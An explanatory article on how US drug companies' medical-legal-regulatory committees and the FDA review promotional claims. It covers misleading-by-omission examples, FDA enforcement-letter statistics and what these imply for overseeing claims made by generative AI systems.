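# What pharmaceutical promotional review can teach about governing claims made by AI models

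## Drug claims, the approved label and who checks them

In pharmaceutical promotional review, drug companies check their own advertisements, brochures, websites and sales materials before using them. In the United States, a committee of the company's medical, legal and regulatory staff compares the claims in each piece with the evidence and with the prescribing information that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for the drug. The committee then approves the piece or sends it back for changes. Does approving claims before use stop the misleading ones? Could the practice work for a generative AI system, which may write millions of claims that no person reads before the user does?

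The FDA approves a drug and its label, but the company normally approves the promotion and sends the FDA a copy when the piece first appears. *Drug Promotion*, a short video in which FDA pharmacists explain the rules, says that in most cases federal law does not let the agency require a review in advance. As a result, the public may see advertisements that break the law before the FDA can stop them, as the agency acknowledged in a 2015 statement quoted in a Florida Department of Health factsheet.

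### Why the company approves and the FDA does not

Misleading promotion can make a drug "misbranded", which makes it unlawful to sell. Section 502 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Misbranded drugs and devices*, sets out when a drug is misbranded. Two of its paragraphs matter most for promotion.

Under section 502(a), a drug is misbranded if its labeling is "false or misleading in any particular". Labeling covers much more than the label. Under 21 CFR 202.1 (*Prescription Drug Advertising*), it includes brochures, mailings, calendars, slides, films and similar material that a company puts out about a drug.

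Section 502(n) requires print and broadcast advertisements to include a true statement of the drug's name, its ingredients and, in brief, its effectiveness, side effects and contraindications (when a patient should not take it). It applies only to material that the drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor issues or causes someone else to issue. Congress introduced the duty to summarize risks and effectiveness in 1962, and the FDA adopted its first prescription drug advertising regulations in 1963, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

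In the same paragraph, Congress barred the FDA from issuing a regulation under 502(n) that requires prior approval of an advertisement's content, except "in extraordinary circumstances". The FDA has defined that exception narrowly. Under 21 CFR 202.1, it can require prior approval only if there is information, not yet widely publicized in the medical literature, that a drug may cause deaths or serious damage. It must first have told the company to include that information in its advertisements, and the company must have failed to produce an adequate plan for doing so. The requirement ends once the danger is widely known. *Promotion of FDA-Regulated Medical Products*, a guide from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, describes the power as rarely used.

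The limit in 502(n) applies to advertisements, not to labeling. But the FDA states in its *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* that companies do not need its approval before using either, except in rare instances. Companies do send some pieces to the agency early, because they want its comments or because special rules apply to the drug or to television, but sending a piece in is not the same as needing permission to use it.

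The marketing team drafts a typical piece and attaches references for its claims. In the law firm Manatt's *Promotional Review Best Practices*, the medical reviewer checks that the references support the claims, and the legal and regulatory reviewers check that the claims tie back to the label. Mondaq's *Pharmaceutical Advertising 2022* (2022) advises companies to have procedures for passing a dispute upward if the reviewers cannot agree. After approval, the company uses the piece and files a copy on Form FDA 2253 with the FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP). If OPDP staff find a violation, they may send an untitled letter or, if the violation is significant, a warning letter. They usually ask the company to stop using the piece, and the FDA may also ask for a corrective advertisement if the original seriously threatens public health.

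Changes to the rules were pending at the end of 2026, but neither of the main proposals would make the FDA responsible for routine approval. One concerns television and radio ads, where a company may give only the drug's most important risks (the "major statement") if it also tells the audience where to find the full label. The FDA wants to remove that option. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) gave December 2026 as the target for a proposed rule. Zywicki's opinion piece against the plan, *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (2026), described it in November as still in its early stages.

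In the other proposal, part of its April 2026 budget request, the FDA asked Congress for a new power to treat a drug as misbranded when a consumer advertisement creates a misleading impression or lacks fair balance. Beier and Osborn, in *Trump's New Drug Advertising Proposals Fall Short on Public Health*, object that current law already prohibits such advertisements. Both have held senior posts in the drug industry and so have an interest in the outcome, but they seem to be right about the text of the existing regulation. An advertisement that breaks 502(n) or its rules already makes the company's stock of the drug misbranded.

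### The label and the evidence behind a claim

A promotional claim is a statement or implied message about a product, made by or for its seller to encourage its use. The FDA allows "reminder" advertisements, which name a drug without giving its use, and these need no risk information because they make no claim about what the drug does. The FDA's *Basics of Drug Ads* gives the example of a reminder for an asthma drug, in which a drawing of lungs would imply what the drug is for. Reviewers therefore have to find the claims in a piece, including any made by pictures, before they can check them.

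Reviewers first check a drug claim against the label. Here "label" means the prescribing information, not the sticker on the bottle. It records what the FDA and the company have agreed about the drug's uses, dosing and known risks. An advertisement for a newly approved drug may not recommend or suggest a use that is not on the label. It must also disclose the label's side effects and contraindications for the uses it promotes, in a shorter form for broadcast.

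Companies often want to go beyond the label's text, for instance to report how patients in the approved group felt about the treatment. FDAnews' *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Medical Product Communications* (2018) summarizes the FDA's test for such claims. The company asks whether the claim keeps to the label's conditions of use, whether it changes the balance of risk and benefit in a way that could do harm, and whether a patient could still use the drug safely by following the label. A claim that passes is consistent with the label, but it still needs support that is "scientifically appropriate and statistically sound", according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2018). Many kinds of study can qualify, but speculation and badly designed studies do not.

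Claims that a drug is safer, more effective or more widely useful than the label allows need stronger evidence, usually "substantial evidence". The regulation defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, including clinical studies, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug is safe and effective for the use in question. Well-documented clinical experience is sometimes enough instead. A company that wants to call its drug better than a competitor's needs evidence of that strength for the specific advantage it claims.

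The label makes reviewing drug claims much easier than fact-checking in general, because the reviewer starts from a text that a regulator has already examined. For many claims, the job is to compare two passages. But the comparison cannot settle how a reader will interpret a claim that matches the label word for word.

### How accurate statements mislead

The regulation lists 20 ways in which an advertisement is misleading and another 13 in which it may be. Many of them, such as quotations out of context, laboratory results that look like clinical ones, and graphs with unlabeled axes, can mislead without any false statement.

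Suppose an invented drug, Drug Q, has a label that gives an average fall in blood pressure of 8 points and calls for monthly blood tests to catch liver damage. Its maker could go wrong in these ways:

- An advertisement puts the average fall in blood pressure at 18 points. This is false.
- An advertisement reports that a trial found no significant difference in strokes between Drug Q and the leading brand. The trial did find that, but it followed 60 people for three months and could hardly have detected a difference. Readers will conclude that the two drugs protect equally well, which nobody has shown.
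- An advertisement tells patients that Drug Q is one pill a day and that most people reach their target within eight weeks. Both statements are true. It leaves out the liver tests, so it misleads by omission.

Anyone with the label can catch the wrong number. Catching the stroke claim requires knowing how little a null result from a small trial shows, and this misuse is common enough that the regulation lists it separately. The missing liver tests are harder to catch because a reviewer has no sentence to mark as wrong. The legal standard still covers them, because an advertisement fails if it leaves out facts that matter given its claims or given what may happen to people who use the drug as it suggests.

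Besides mentioning the risks, the company has to give them prominence and detail comparable to those of the benefits, a requirement called fair balance. The regulation even covers typography, layout, contrast and white space. The FDA's FAQs give the example of the words "benefits" and "disadvantages" set in the same type size, but with color and contrast that make "benefits" far easier to notice. A company also can't correct a misleading headline with an accurate note elsewhere in the advertisement, because the qualification has to appear with the part that needs it.

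These rules rest on the idea of net impression, the message an audience takes from the whole piece, including its images, emphasis and omissions. The fullest explanation is in FDA's *Presenting Risk Information in Prescription Drug and Medical Device Promotion* (2009). In one of its examples, a television advertisement for a cholesterol drug, the voiceover lists the major risks accurately while loud, upbeat music plays and the picture cuts quickly between contented patients. Viewers may fail to take in the risks even though every word is true. In another, a journal advertisement for an arthritis drug has three large headlines about benefits and, in small type at the bottom, a line about serious infections that begins "Like all arthritis medications". A doctor may come away thinking the drug is safer than it is, even if the statements are accurate.

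The FDA judges a promotional piece by the impression it would give a reasonable consumer, or a reasonable health professional if the piece is for professionals. It borrows the Federal Trade Commission's principle that a claim can have more than one reasonable meaning, and that the seller is liable if any of them is false. It allows for doctors' greater knowledge but cites research finding that they have the same cognitive biases as everyone else.

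The 2009 document is a non-binding draft, but the underlying prohibition is binding, and the FDA has recently relied on net impression more visibly. *Beyond The Fine Print*, a June 2026 article by lawyers in Life Science Leader, describes net impression as a recurring theme in that year's letters and interprets this as heavier enforcement of an old standard. A review committee therefore can't just approve each sentence. Someone also has to review the finished piece, with its pictures and sound, roughly as the audience will encounter it.

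### When a model writes the claim

A model-generated claim is a factual statement or implied message that a generative AI system produces, often in fresh words for each user. It can mislead in all the ways an advertisement can. A chatbot that describes Drug Q only as one pill a day has left out the same liver tests. But a model-generated claim differs from a promotional claim in ways that affect whether anyone could review it.

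In pharmaceutical promotional review, a committee approves a particular piece, and the company publishes it as approved. An AI model composes its answer after the user asks, so reviewers can approve beforehand only the model, its instructions and whatever source material it draws on. The impression an answer leaves also depends on the question and the rest of the conversation, which no reviewer could have seen.

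A chatbot's claim about a drug may have no seller behind it. Section 502(n) applies to a drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor. The FDA's authority over a claim depends on who makes it, as AgencyIQ's *FDA gives companies leeway to go after misinformation, but not free reign* explains, and the general public mostly falls outside that authority. When independent people spread misinformation about a drug online, one of the agency's responses has been a draft policy that supports FDA-sanctioned replies by the drug's maker. In September 2025, the US health department named AI-generated health content and chatbot interactions among the areas where it would expand oversight of drug promotion. Ropes & Gray doubts that the government has the authority for all of this, since the FDA has acknowledged that it cannot effectively rein in influencers and telehealth companies that neither make or distribute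 a drug nor act for a company that does. A general-purpose chatbot whose developer has no tie to the drug's maker seems to fall into the same gap.

There may also be no approved label to check an AI model's claim against. People ask chatbots about tenancy law, used cars and the causes of wars, and for most such questions no regulator has approved a reference text in advance. A checker then has to decide which sources to trust before judging whether the claim is right.

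These differences do not always occur together. A drug company's chatbot answering questions about the company's product has a seller and a label and lacks only the fixed text. A general assistant answering the same questions can still draw on the label but usually has no seller. It has neither a seller nor a label when someone asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit.

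## How a company review committee approves a claim

The review committee usually has one medical, one legal and one regulatory reviewer, and people in the industry call it MLR or PRC, for promotional review committee. It reviews brochures, slide decks, videos, emails and social media, and Manatt recommends that it also check the metadata of a company's website. Companies form these committees because they expect government scrutiny, according to *How to Improve Life Sciences Promotional Review Committees Using Service Operations Principles*, an article in Pharmaceutical Executive by the industry lawyer Jessica Akers. Each company runs its committee differently, so the sequence below is typical but not universal.

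### From concept to filing

1. Concept. The marketing team describes its idea before anyone produces the piece. Dankiewicz, in *Time to Review Your Promotional Review?*, recommends this for videos and other complex material, because early advice can save several rounds of edits and the cost of redoing finished work.
2. Draft. Marketers, often with an advertising agency, write the piece and attach a reference to each claim. A good annotation leads to a passage, such as a particular table in the label, so that the reviewer doesn't have to search a 40-page document. Dankiewicz suggests a checklist that the marketers must complete before they submit anything, with working references as one of the items.
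3. Separate review. Each reviewer reads the piece alone and writes comments. Lazarus, who wrote about these committees as a medical affairs director at the drug company Shire, wanted material a full week before the meeting.
4. Meeting. The reviewers and the marketers go through the comments that conflict or that marketing disputes.
5. Revision. Marketing makes the changes, and a proofreader compares the new version with what the committee asked for. This often spares the committee a second reading.
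6. Final approval. The reviewers sign off on an exact version, which the company stores with its references. (In the UK, a named signatory has to certify it.)
7. Filing. The regulatory reviewer sends the piece to the FDA when the company first uses it. For a new drug's launch materials, the committee may decide to ask for the agency's comments beforehand. The FDA aims to reply within 45 days, but claims that do not trace directly to the label can take much longer, as RAPS warns.
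8. Expiry and re-review. Many companies put an end date on an approval. A change to the label can end it sooner, and then someone has to find every piece that repeats the old text.

Many pieces skip some of these steps. If a company only wants an approved advertisement in a different size, the regulatory reviewer may handle it alone. *Building the Future of MLR with AI* (2025), a brochure from the review-software vendor Veeva, describes using business rules to send a large share of content through such shortened reviews, leaving more time for new or risky material. Press releases usually go to another committee.

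### Who can stop a piece

The medical reviewer, generally a doctor, pharmacist or scientist, checks claims against their references. She can stop a claim about patients that is based on laboratory data, or one that reports a trial's numbers correctly but omits the context needed to interpret them. Gottlieb and Overton (2024), in *Medical promotional review*, add that she should also judge the net impression of the whole piece.

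The regulatory reviewer compares the piece with the label and with FDA rules, guidance and recent letters, and can stop a claim that suggests an unapproved use or a layout that plays down the risks. The legal reviewer checks for many of the same problems and for possible violations of other laws, including those on kickbacks, consumer protection, privacy and copyright. This reviewer can stop a claim of superiority over a competitor if no trial has compared the two drugs directly.

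The overlap between the legal and regulatory roles confuses even the people who do the work. Whittlesey (2020), in *Regulatory and Legal Roles in Promotional Review Committee Meetings*, asked about 30 people in the industry how the two roles differ. Several answers, such as making sure that material is truthful and balanced, appeared in nearly the same words for both. One answer about the regulatory role was "Not clearly defined", and one about the legal role was "To slow down the process".

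Most companies, she writes, give the regulatory and legal reviewers equal responsibility. If all three reviewers have to approve, any one of them can block a piece. But in some companies the regulatory reviewer decides alone and consults a lawyer only on particular questions. Others assign each type of material to either the regulatory reviewer or the lawyer. A piece that "passed review" may therefore have had three independent reviewers or fewer.

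In some companies, marketing also signs off on promotional pieces. Dankiewicz treats marketers as project owners who submit pieces to the committee but aren't core members. However, Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *Best Practices as a Legal Reviewer for Promotional Review Committees* (2024) lists marketing among the members, and Vodori's *Why every life science company should benchmark their medical legal regulatory review*, from another seller of review software, reports approval rates for marketing alongside the other three. Marketing's signature presumably means that the brand team is happy with the piece, and marketing can't outvote a reviewer where the company requires every reviewer's consent.

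A reviewer's veto can be appealed, so its strength depends on the rules about who may overrule it. If the committee cannot agree, Manatt advises sending the issue to a senior decision maker with an account of the opportunities and risks, without asking that person to pick a side. Manatt calls this person neutral, which seems optimistic. For disputes between two companies that promote a drug together, it recommends escalating to a senior business executive, who will normally have sales to think about. Lazarus describes an "executive" review committee for the most contentious issues, and Porzio, Bromberg & Newman suggest bringing in compliance or drug safety staff as well as senior leaders.

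### "Cuts heart attacks by 25%"

Suppose the maker of Drug Q, the invented blood pressure pill whose label calls for monthly liver tests, has run a trial in 20,000 adults with high blood pressure who had already had a heart attack. Half took Drug Q and half took a placebo for five years, in addition to their usual treatment. In the placebo group, 400 people (4%) had another heart attack, compared with 300 (3%) in the Drug Q group. The FDA has added the result to the label and approved Drug Q for preventing heart attacks in people like these. Marketing drafts the headline "Drug Q cuts heart attacks by 25%" for a patient brochure.

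The arithmetic is right. The 25% is the relative reduction, which is the difference between the groups divided by the placebo rate, or (4 − 3) / 4. The absolute reduction is 4% − 3%, or 1 percentage point, so 100 people (1 / 0.01) have to take the drug for five years to prevent one heart attack. On average, 96 of those 100 would have had no heart attack anyway, three have one despite the drug, and one avoids a heart attack because of it.

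The same headline of a 25% reduction would also be accurate for a drug that cut the risk of a heart attack from 40% to 30%, or from 0.4% to 0.3%. Doctors would have to treat 10 people to prevent one heart attack in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

The medical reviewer follows the annotation to the label and finds that the numbers match. With 10,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. She objects that the headline leaves out the starting risk, the five-year period and the comparison with placebo. She wants to replace the 25% with the two rates.

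The regulatory reviewer is more worried about who will read the brochure. The trial and the approved use cover people who have already had a heart attack, but the brochure is for anyone with high blood pressure, so as drafted it promotes an unapproved use. He also finds the liver warning in smaller type on the back page and wants it moved next to the benefit claim.

The legal reviewer asks what a reasonable patient would take from the headline. Some will think that 25 of every 100 people who take the pill avoid a heart attack, which is 25 times the real number. Others may think Drug Q protects the heart better than other blood pressure pills. The trial didn't test this, because it compared Drug Q with a placebo.

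Marketing gives way on the audience and the liver warning but wants to keep the 25%, and it has a decent argument. The FDA's *Presenting Quantitative Efficacy and Risk Information in Direct-to-Consumer (DTC) Promotional Labeling* (2023) has a nearly identical example, in which a drug lowers the rate of stroke from 2% to 1%. The agency lets the company advertise a 50% reduction as long as both rates appear right beside it with equal prominence. It cites research that people find relative figures harder to understand than absolute ones, and may find them more favorable. The recommendation is not binding, and the FDA cautions that the document does not settle when a presentation is truthful. Still, a committee that follows it has something to point to if the agency complains. The medical reviewer drops her demand, and the committee approves this:

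> In a five-year trial of adults with high blood pressure who had already had a heart attack, Drug Q reduced the risk of another heart attack by 25% (3% of patients taking Drug Q had one, compared with 4% taking placebo).

The approval comes with conditions:

- The whole sentence appears in one type size, and nobody may lift "25%" out of it for a headline.
- The liver warning and the monthly tests appear on the same page, as noticeably as the benefit.
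- The company may use the sentence only in material for adults who have had a heart attack, or for their doctors.
- The approval ends after 12 months, or at once if the label changes.

A stricter committee might have refused the claim, because some patients will still remember only the 25%, and a sentence such as "about one fewer heart attack for every 100 people treated for five years" would have been plainer. The reviewers are guessing how patients will understand the wording unless someone tests it with them. DeLuca, Rai and colleagues (2025) surveyed US drug companies for *Benchmarking Medical Information Services Beyond the Unsolicited Requests*, and only 6 of the 15 that answered the question checked whether patient material suited readers' health literacy.

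### Reusing approved claims

Once a claim is approved, the company can add it to an approved-claim library, so that reviewers don't have to debate it again for the website, emails and sales slides. The library lists each claim with its evidence, conditions of use and expiry date. Dankiewicz calls a simpler version a core claims document and stresses that someone has to keep it up to date and share it with everyone who writes or reviews. Manatt suggests also agreeing on alternative wording for topics that keep coming up. Moderna built a library partly to prepare for AI tools, according to pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the content lifecycle*. A company could restrict an AI system to the claims in its library.

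Companies also reuse larger blocks, such as a chart with its caption and footnotes. Veeva's brochure describes software that scores how similar a new piece is to an approved one, so reviewers can focus on the differences. This is sensible up to a point, but small differences can matter a great deal. pharmaphorum's *Is AI the missing link in fixing MLR* warns that a single adjective can overstate a benefit and that a carefully limited comparison can turn into an absolute claim. If a copywriter shortens the Drug Q sentence by deleting "who had already had a heart attack", the software will score the two versions as nearly identical, even though the company will now be promoting an unapproved use.

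Approved claims can mislead in combination even when they are copied word for word. Suppose the library also contains a well-supported claim that most people taking Drug Q reach their blood pressure target within eight weeks. A designer making a brochure for heart attack patients puts the two claims side by side and follows the conditions on each. Readers will conclude that the pill starts protecting their hearts within eight weeks. The trial, which counted heart attacks over five years, did not show that.

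The brochure fails on net impression, and a committee cannot avoid this by approving combinations of claims in advance because there are too many. A library of 50 claims contains 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible sets of three, not counting different pictures or orderings.

A library can also spread a mistake efficiently. In 2020, after a trial, a judge found that Johnson & Johnson and its subsidiary Ethicon had deceived doctors and patients about the risks of their pelvic mesh implants. The implants were medical devices, not drugs, but the review process was much the same. According to the Superior Court of California's *Statement of Decision*, medical, regulatory and legal managers approved all the marketing material at the national level. The review team's job included checking that the material's claims were consistent with claims the company's global marketing teams had developed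 and had approved beforehand. Sales representatives across the country then ordered the material from one online library.

The judge found that the company had known since the first product's launch in 1998 that the mesh could cause severe, long-term complications, and that its marketing concealed or played down those risks. The instructions that came with the devices were also deceptively incomplete. Any review that checks claims against a reference text can miss this kind of omission, because a brochure that leaves out a complication will match instructions that also leave it out. To catch it, the reviewer has to know that the reference is incomplete and be willing to say so.

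### Time, staff and cost

Most published figures on review time come from vendors that sell software or services to speed it up. Vodori puts the average job at 14.8 days in 2025, a day longer than in 2024, with about half of that time in review. Veeva gives a global average of 21 days to approval. *From Checkpoint to Input* (2026), published by Klick, a marketing agency with its own review platform, cites 24 days from the consulting firm EY. These companies have different customers and may not measure from the same start and end points, so the figures don't show which review process is fastest, but they suggest that two to three and a half weeks is normal.

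Reviewers often send pieces back. In Vodori's figures, legal reviewers approve 56% of pieces on first review, compared with 65% for regulatory reviewers, 67% for medical reviewers and 79% for marketing. Klick uses another vendor figure, that 26% of pieces are returned for changes, to calculate that a campaign of 10 pieces has a 95% chance of at least one return (1 − 0.74¹⁰). This assumes that each piece's result is independent of the others. Pieces in one campaign share claims and reviewers, so returns probably cluster, and the true chance is likely lower.

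Klick reports that reviewers send back 12% or less of its clients' pieces, across 40,144 submissions, and credits the early involvement of regulatory experts. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between Klick's clients and another vendor's customers, with different definitions of a return. A high first-round approval rate can also mean that the reviewer was lenient, rather than that marketing prepared the piece well.

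DeLuca and colleagues provide better evidence on workload. In 2023 they surveyed medical information departments at all 35 member companies of an industry consortium. These departments answer questions from doctors and patients, and in about half of the companies they also review promotion. The median was about 16 hours a week reading material before meetings and 6 hours in them, with more around a launch. Lazarus's older rule of thumb was two hours of work alone for every hour in a meeting. By his count, a committee that meets for six hours a week takes up about half of each member's job, so three reviewers take up nearly one and a half full-time posts, not counting the marketers, the proofreader or the person who runs the meetings.

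Few companies seem to know what staff they need for the medical review of promotion. Eleven of the 15 that answered DeLuca and colleagues' question had no staffing benchmark. Public figures on cost are also poor. Klick says that one client cut the cost of rework by 11%, but doesn't name the client or give the amount.

Gottlieb and Overton's survey of medical reviewers suggests that they fit reviews in around other duties. Only 15% of respondents had a dedicated reviewer, 62% said their company gave formal training, and 69% said it stretched existing staff to cover the extra reviews at a product launch. The survey drew 42 responses from 556 companies, and both authors work for a firm that sells review services, so these percentages are rough at best. The launch figure is still worrying, because companies make the most new claims about a drug at launch, when doctors know least about it.

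The pharmaphorum article on AI cites industry benchmarks in which US companies produced 29% more promotional material in a year, while field staff rarely or never used 77% of what the committees had approved. If these figures are even roughly right, companies would free more reviewing time by producing fewer pieces than by adopting most software.

### Pressure inside the committee

All the reviewers work for the company that profits if the claim sells the drug. Much of the advice to them is about how to disagree without becoming an obstacle. Akers calls marketing the committee's customer and the review a service to it. Manatt recommends offering alternatives instead of a flat "no", and suggests that reviewers comment outside their own field mainly when marketing has indicated that it would help. The advice has a sensible purpose, since marketers will learn to avoid a committee that only says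 no. But a lawyer who notices a statistical trick ought to mention it whether or not marketing would find that helpful.

Deadlines also give reviewers a reason to approve. A late approval can delay a launch and cost sales, and everyone will know who was reviewing the piece, while a misleading brochure may never cause the company trouble. Fatigue probably makes this worse. Whittlesey writes of "hour upon hour" at the review table, and Lazarus warns that constant emails and requests for approval outside meetings wear people down. None of the surveys measured whether tired or hurried reviewers miss more misleading claims, though they probably do.

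Reviewers also disagree with one another. Akers describes one member of a department approving wording that another member later rejects. She also complains about reviewers who block a piece by citing a "risk" to the company without saying what the risk is. Such inconsistency annoys marketers, but it also lets them do what Whittlesey calls "forum shopping", taking a question to whichever reviewer is most likely to say yes. Lazarus's remedy is to keep the same people on the committee and apply the same rules from one meeting to the next. That makes decisions more predictable, but it won't make them stricter if the regular reviewer is lenient.

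The US government has regulated these incentives, at least in companies that have already been in trouble. HHS OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2024) is a five-year deal between the health department's inspector general and the drug maker QOL Medical, which was settling a case with the government. It requires written policies for qualified staff to review promotional material and escalate concerns. It also requires policies on pay and bonuses for people in promotional roles, which it defines to include those who review promotional material. The compliance officer must be able to go to the board at any time and may not report to the general counsel or the chief financial officer. Senior managers, including the heads of marketing and sales, must certify each year that their units comply, and an outside organization checks the company's systems.

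Reviewers can still veto a claim, and the company has good reason to respect their vetoes. Lawyers can point executives to the financial risk without having to win an argument about ethics. Akers notes that federal lawsuits over promotion have cost companies hundreds of millions of dollars and damaged their share prices. In the mesh case, the judge imposed $1,250 for each of about 275,000 violations, a total of nearly $344 million, according to Justia's *California v. Johnson & Johnson*. An appeals court upheld $302 million of it in 2022.

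I expect liability to work best on claims that a lawyer can recognize as dangerous, such as an unapproved use in a headline, and less well on an omission that the whole company has got used to. Liability is also slow. California sued 18 years after the first mesh product went on sale, and the appeal extended the case to 24 years after that date. The amount upheld was about 0.4% of Johnson & Johnson's net worth, which the parties had agreed was $70.4 billion.

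### What sales staff say

A committee can approve the slides a sales representative shows a doctor, but it can't approve their conversation. Companies use training and scripts to try to keep the conversation close to the approved material. Ethicon trained its representatives in the approved messages and in how to answer doctors who raised concerns about complications. When doctors gave talks to patients under one of its marketing programs, the company required them to use its visual aids and guided them to read the full presentation aloud.

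A company's one-on-one conversations with doctors leave little for anyone to check. The appeals court threw out only the part of the mesh penalties that covered these conversations, because nobody had proved that the company made deceptive statements in them, MedTech Dive reported. The printed material from the same campaign was still available as evidence years later.

Some integrity agreements therefore require monitoring after a claim is approved. Law Insider's *Field Force Monitoring and Review Efforts* reproduces a clause that required AstraZeneca to send observers with its sales representatives, monitor its speaker programs and examine other records of contacts with doctors, looking for off-label promotion and other improper conduct. Observers can attend only a sample of visits, and representatives will probably be more careful than usual when observed.

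## What the FDA sees and how often it acts

Drug companies file about 150,000 promotional pieces a year with the FDA. In 2024 the agency's drug promotion office, OPDP, sent five letters objecting to promotion. On one day in September 2025, the FDA sent drug manufacturers 61 such letters. Companies study these letters to learn what the rules mean, and outsiders often treat them as a measure of how well companies comply.

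### How OPDP learns of a problem

Most promotional pieces reach OPDP through companies' Form FDA 2253 filings, but FDA staff may never read them. Sullivan, Aikin and colleagues, who work at the FDA, wrote in *Prescription Drug Promotion from 2001-2014* (2016) that the agency may be unable to review every submission because there are so many. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that staff reviewed only a small percentage of the advertising material they received, according to *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration* (Nguyen, Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues, 2013).

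The system also relies on companies to file their promotional pieces. Covington (2026) reports that in March 2026 OPDP objected to a web page for Lucemyra, a drug for opioid withdrawal, and noted that the company had not submitted the page when it went up. Sullivan and colleagues searched the FDA's letters and concluded that failure to file was uncommon, but the letters are limited evidence of this because the FDA can only write about unfiled pieces it happens to find.

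FDA learns of some of these through complaints. Its *Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) Metrics* lists health professionals, consumers, law firms and drug companies as sources. Competing drug companies are probably the best informed of these sources and have the most to gain. OPDP aims to acknowledge a complaint within 30 days but publishes no target for deciding one. Its Bad Ad program teaches health professionals to recognize and report misleading promotion.

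OPDP staff look for problems themselves, too. In August 2026 the office sent an untitled letter about an exhibit booth at the American Psychiatric Association's annual meeting, where a company was promoting an unapproved drug. Wicks, Levy and Wasserstein (2026), in *OPDP’s Latest Reminder on Preapproval Promotion*, took this as a sign that staff still walk the exhibit halls. The FDA also sent Arcutis an untitled letter about a television interview in which its spokesperson, the gymnast Simone Biles, talked about the benefits of its drug Zoryve and left out the risks (RAPS, *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*). The FDA says it now also uses AI to monitor advertisements.

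### What a letter requires

Untitled letters and warning letters both describe the alleged violation and cite the law. In an untitled letter, the FDA asks the company to stop the violation and reply in writing, but does not threaten enforcement. In a warning letter, the FDA requires the company to correct the violation and reply within 15 days, and warns that it may otherwise take enforcement action. FDA staff must then check whether the company has fixed the problem.

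Enforcement can mean seizing the drug, seeking a court injunction or prosecuting. With a few exceptions, the FDA doesn't have to send a letter before taking these steps, and sending one doesn't commit it to taking them. Both kinds of letter contain agency allegations that no court has tested.

### Five letters for 150,000 pieces

OPDP publishes its workload each January in FDA's newsletter *The Brief Summary*. The figures below are from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 issues. A submission may contain several promotional pieces.

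| Year | Submissions | Pieces | Letters | Pieces per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over 64,000 | over 140,000 | 4 | about 35,000 |
| 2023 | over 67,000 | over 139,000 | 5 | about 28,000 |
| 2024 | over 70,000 | over 150,000 | 5 | about 30,000 |

An optimist could read the last row as showing that 99.997% of drug promotion is acceptable. It doesn't, because the number of letters depends on four things:

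> letters = pieces × share that mislead × share of those that staff read × share of those that lead to a letter

OPDP publishes only the number of promotional pieces it receives and the number of letters it sends. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the roughly 140,000 pieces it received in 2022 was misleading, for a total of 1,400. If staff read a tenth of those and wrote to the company about one in 35 of the ones they read, they sent four letters. Now suppose that only 1 in 10,000 was misleading, for a total of 14. If staff read half of those and wrote about four of the seven, they also sent four letters. The first case has 100 times as much misleading promotion as the second, but the published figures are the same.

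Even this formula is too simple, because some letters concern material that nobody filed. One letter can also cover several pieces, and a misleading claim that a company repeats in 50 brochures may lead to only one letter. The filings don't show how many people saw a piece, so a national television advertisement counts the same as an email to a few hundred doctors.

The ratio is an even weaker measure of the quality of company review. Committees review drafts before the company files anything, so the FDA's figures leave out the misleading drafts they stop. A letter shows at most that one piece got through. In May 2026, for instance, OPDP objected to two emails from QOL Medical, whose 2024 agreement with the health department requires qualified staff to review its promotion. The letter doesn't show whether those reviewers missed the problems OPDP saw, disagreed that they were problems, or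 never received the emails. It also doesn't show how many other emails they corrected.

For the same reasons, an AI developer could not use a low number of complaints from regulators to show that its model rarely misleads people. The developer would need to know how many answers someone had checked and how good the checking was.

### Letters since 1997

People often mix up three different counts of FDA letters about drug promotion. King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) gives all three for 2025. Drug manufacturers received 10 warning letters, or 74 letters if untitled letters are included. The total rises to over 200 when it also includes letters to online shops, telehealth companies and compounding pharmacies, which prepare their own versions of drugs.

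The total of both kinds of letter to manufacturers is the most useful count for comparing years. Nguyen and colleagues collected the letters that the FDA posted online from 1997 to 2011. OPDP and its predecessor sent more than 100 in each of the first three years and then fewer almost every year until 2007, when they sent 20. The number rose to 52 in 2010 and then fell again. Pink Sheet's *FDA's Rx Promotion Citation Drought Continued In 2015* (2016) reported nine letters for 2015, a record low at the time. Brennan's *OPDP Enforcement Letters in 2018* (2019) reported even fewer in 2017 and 2018.

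The FDA reports that OPDP sent between four and six letters a year from 2021 to 2024. Hall Render's *Summer Is Heating Up With Two New OPDP Untitled Letters* (2024) gives the breakdown for 2023, and Hall Render's *Enforcement Marches On* (2025) gives it for 2024. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026.

| Year | Warning letters | Untitled letters | Total | Source |
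|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 15 | 143 | 162 (four of unknown type) | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 2002 | 1 | 26 | 27 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 2010 | 12 | 40 | 52 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| 2017 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Brennan |
| 2018 | 2 | 5 | 7 | Brennan |
| 2023 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Hall Render |
| 2024 | 0 | 5 | 5 | Hall Render |
| 2025 | 10 | 64 | 74 | King & Spalding |
| 2026, first half | 1 | 19 | 20 | Covington |

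The decline is steeper relative to the amount of promotion. In 2001 companies filed about 32,000 pieces, not counting internet material, and the office sent 69 letters, about one for every 470 pieces. By 2024 it was sending one for every 30,000.

Almost all of the 2025 surge happened on September 9. Manufacturers had received only five letters earlier that year. EMARKETER's *FDA Drug Ad Enforcement Surged in 2025* (2026) counts 61 on that day, which leaves eight for the rest of the year.

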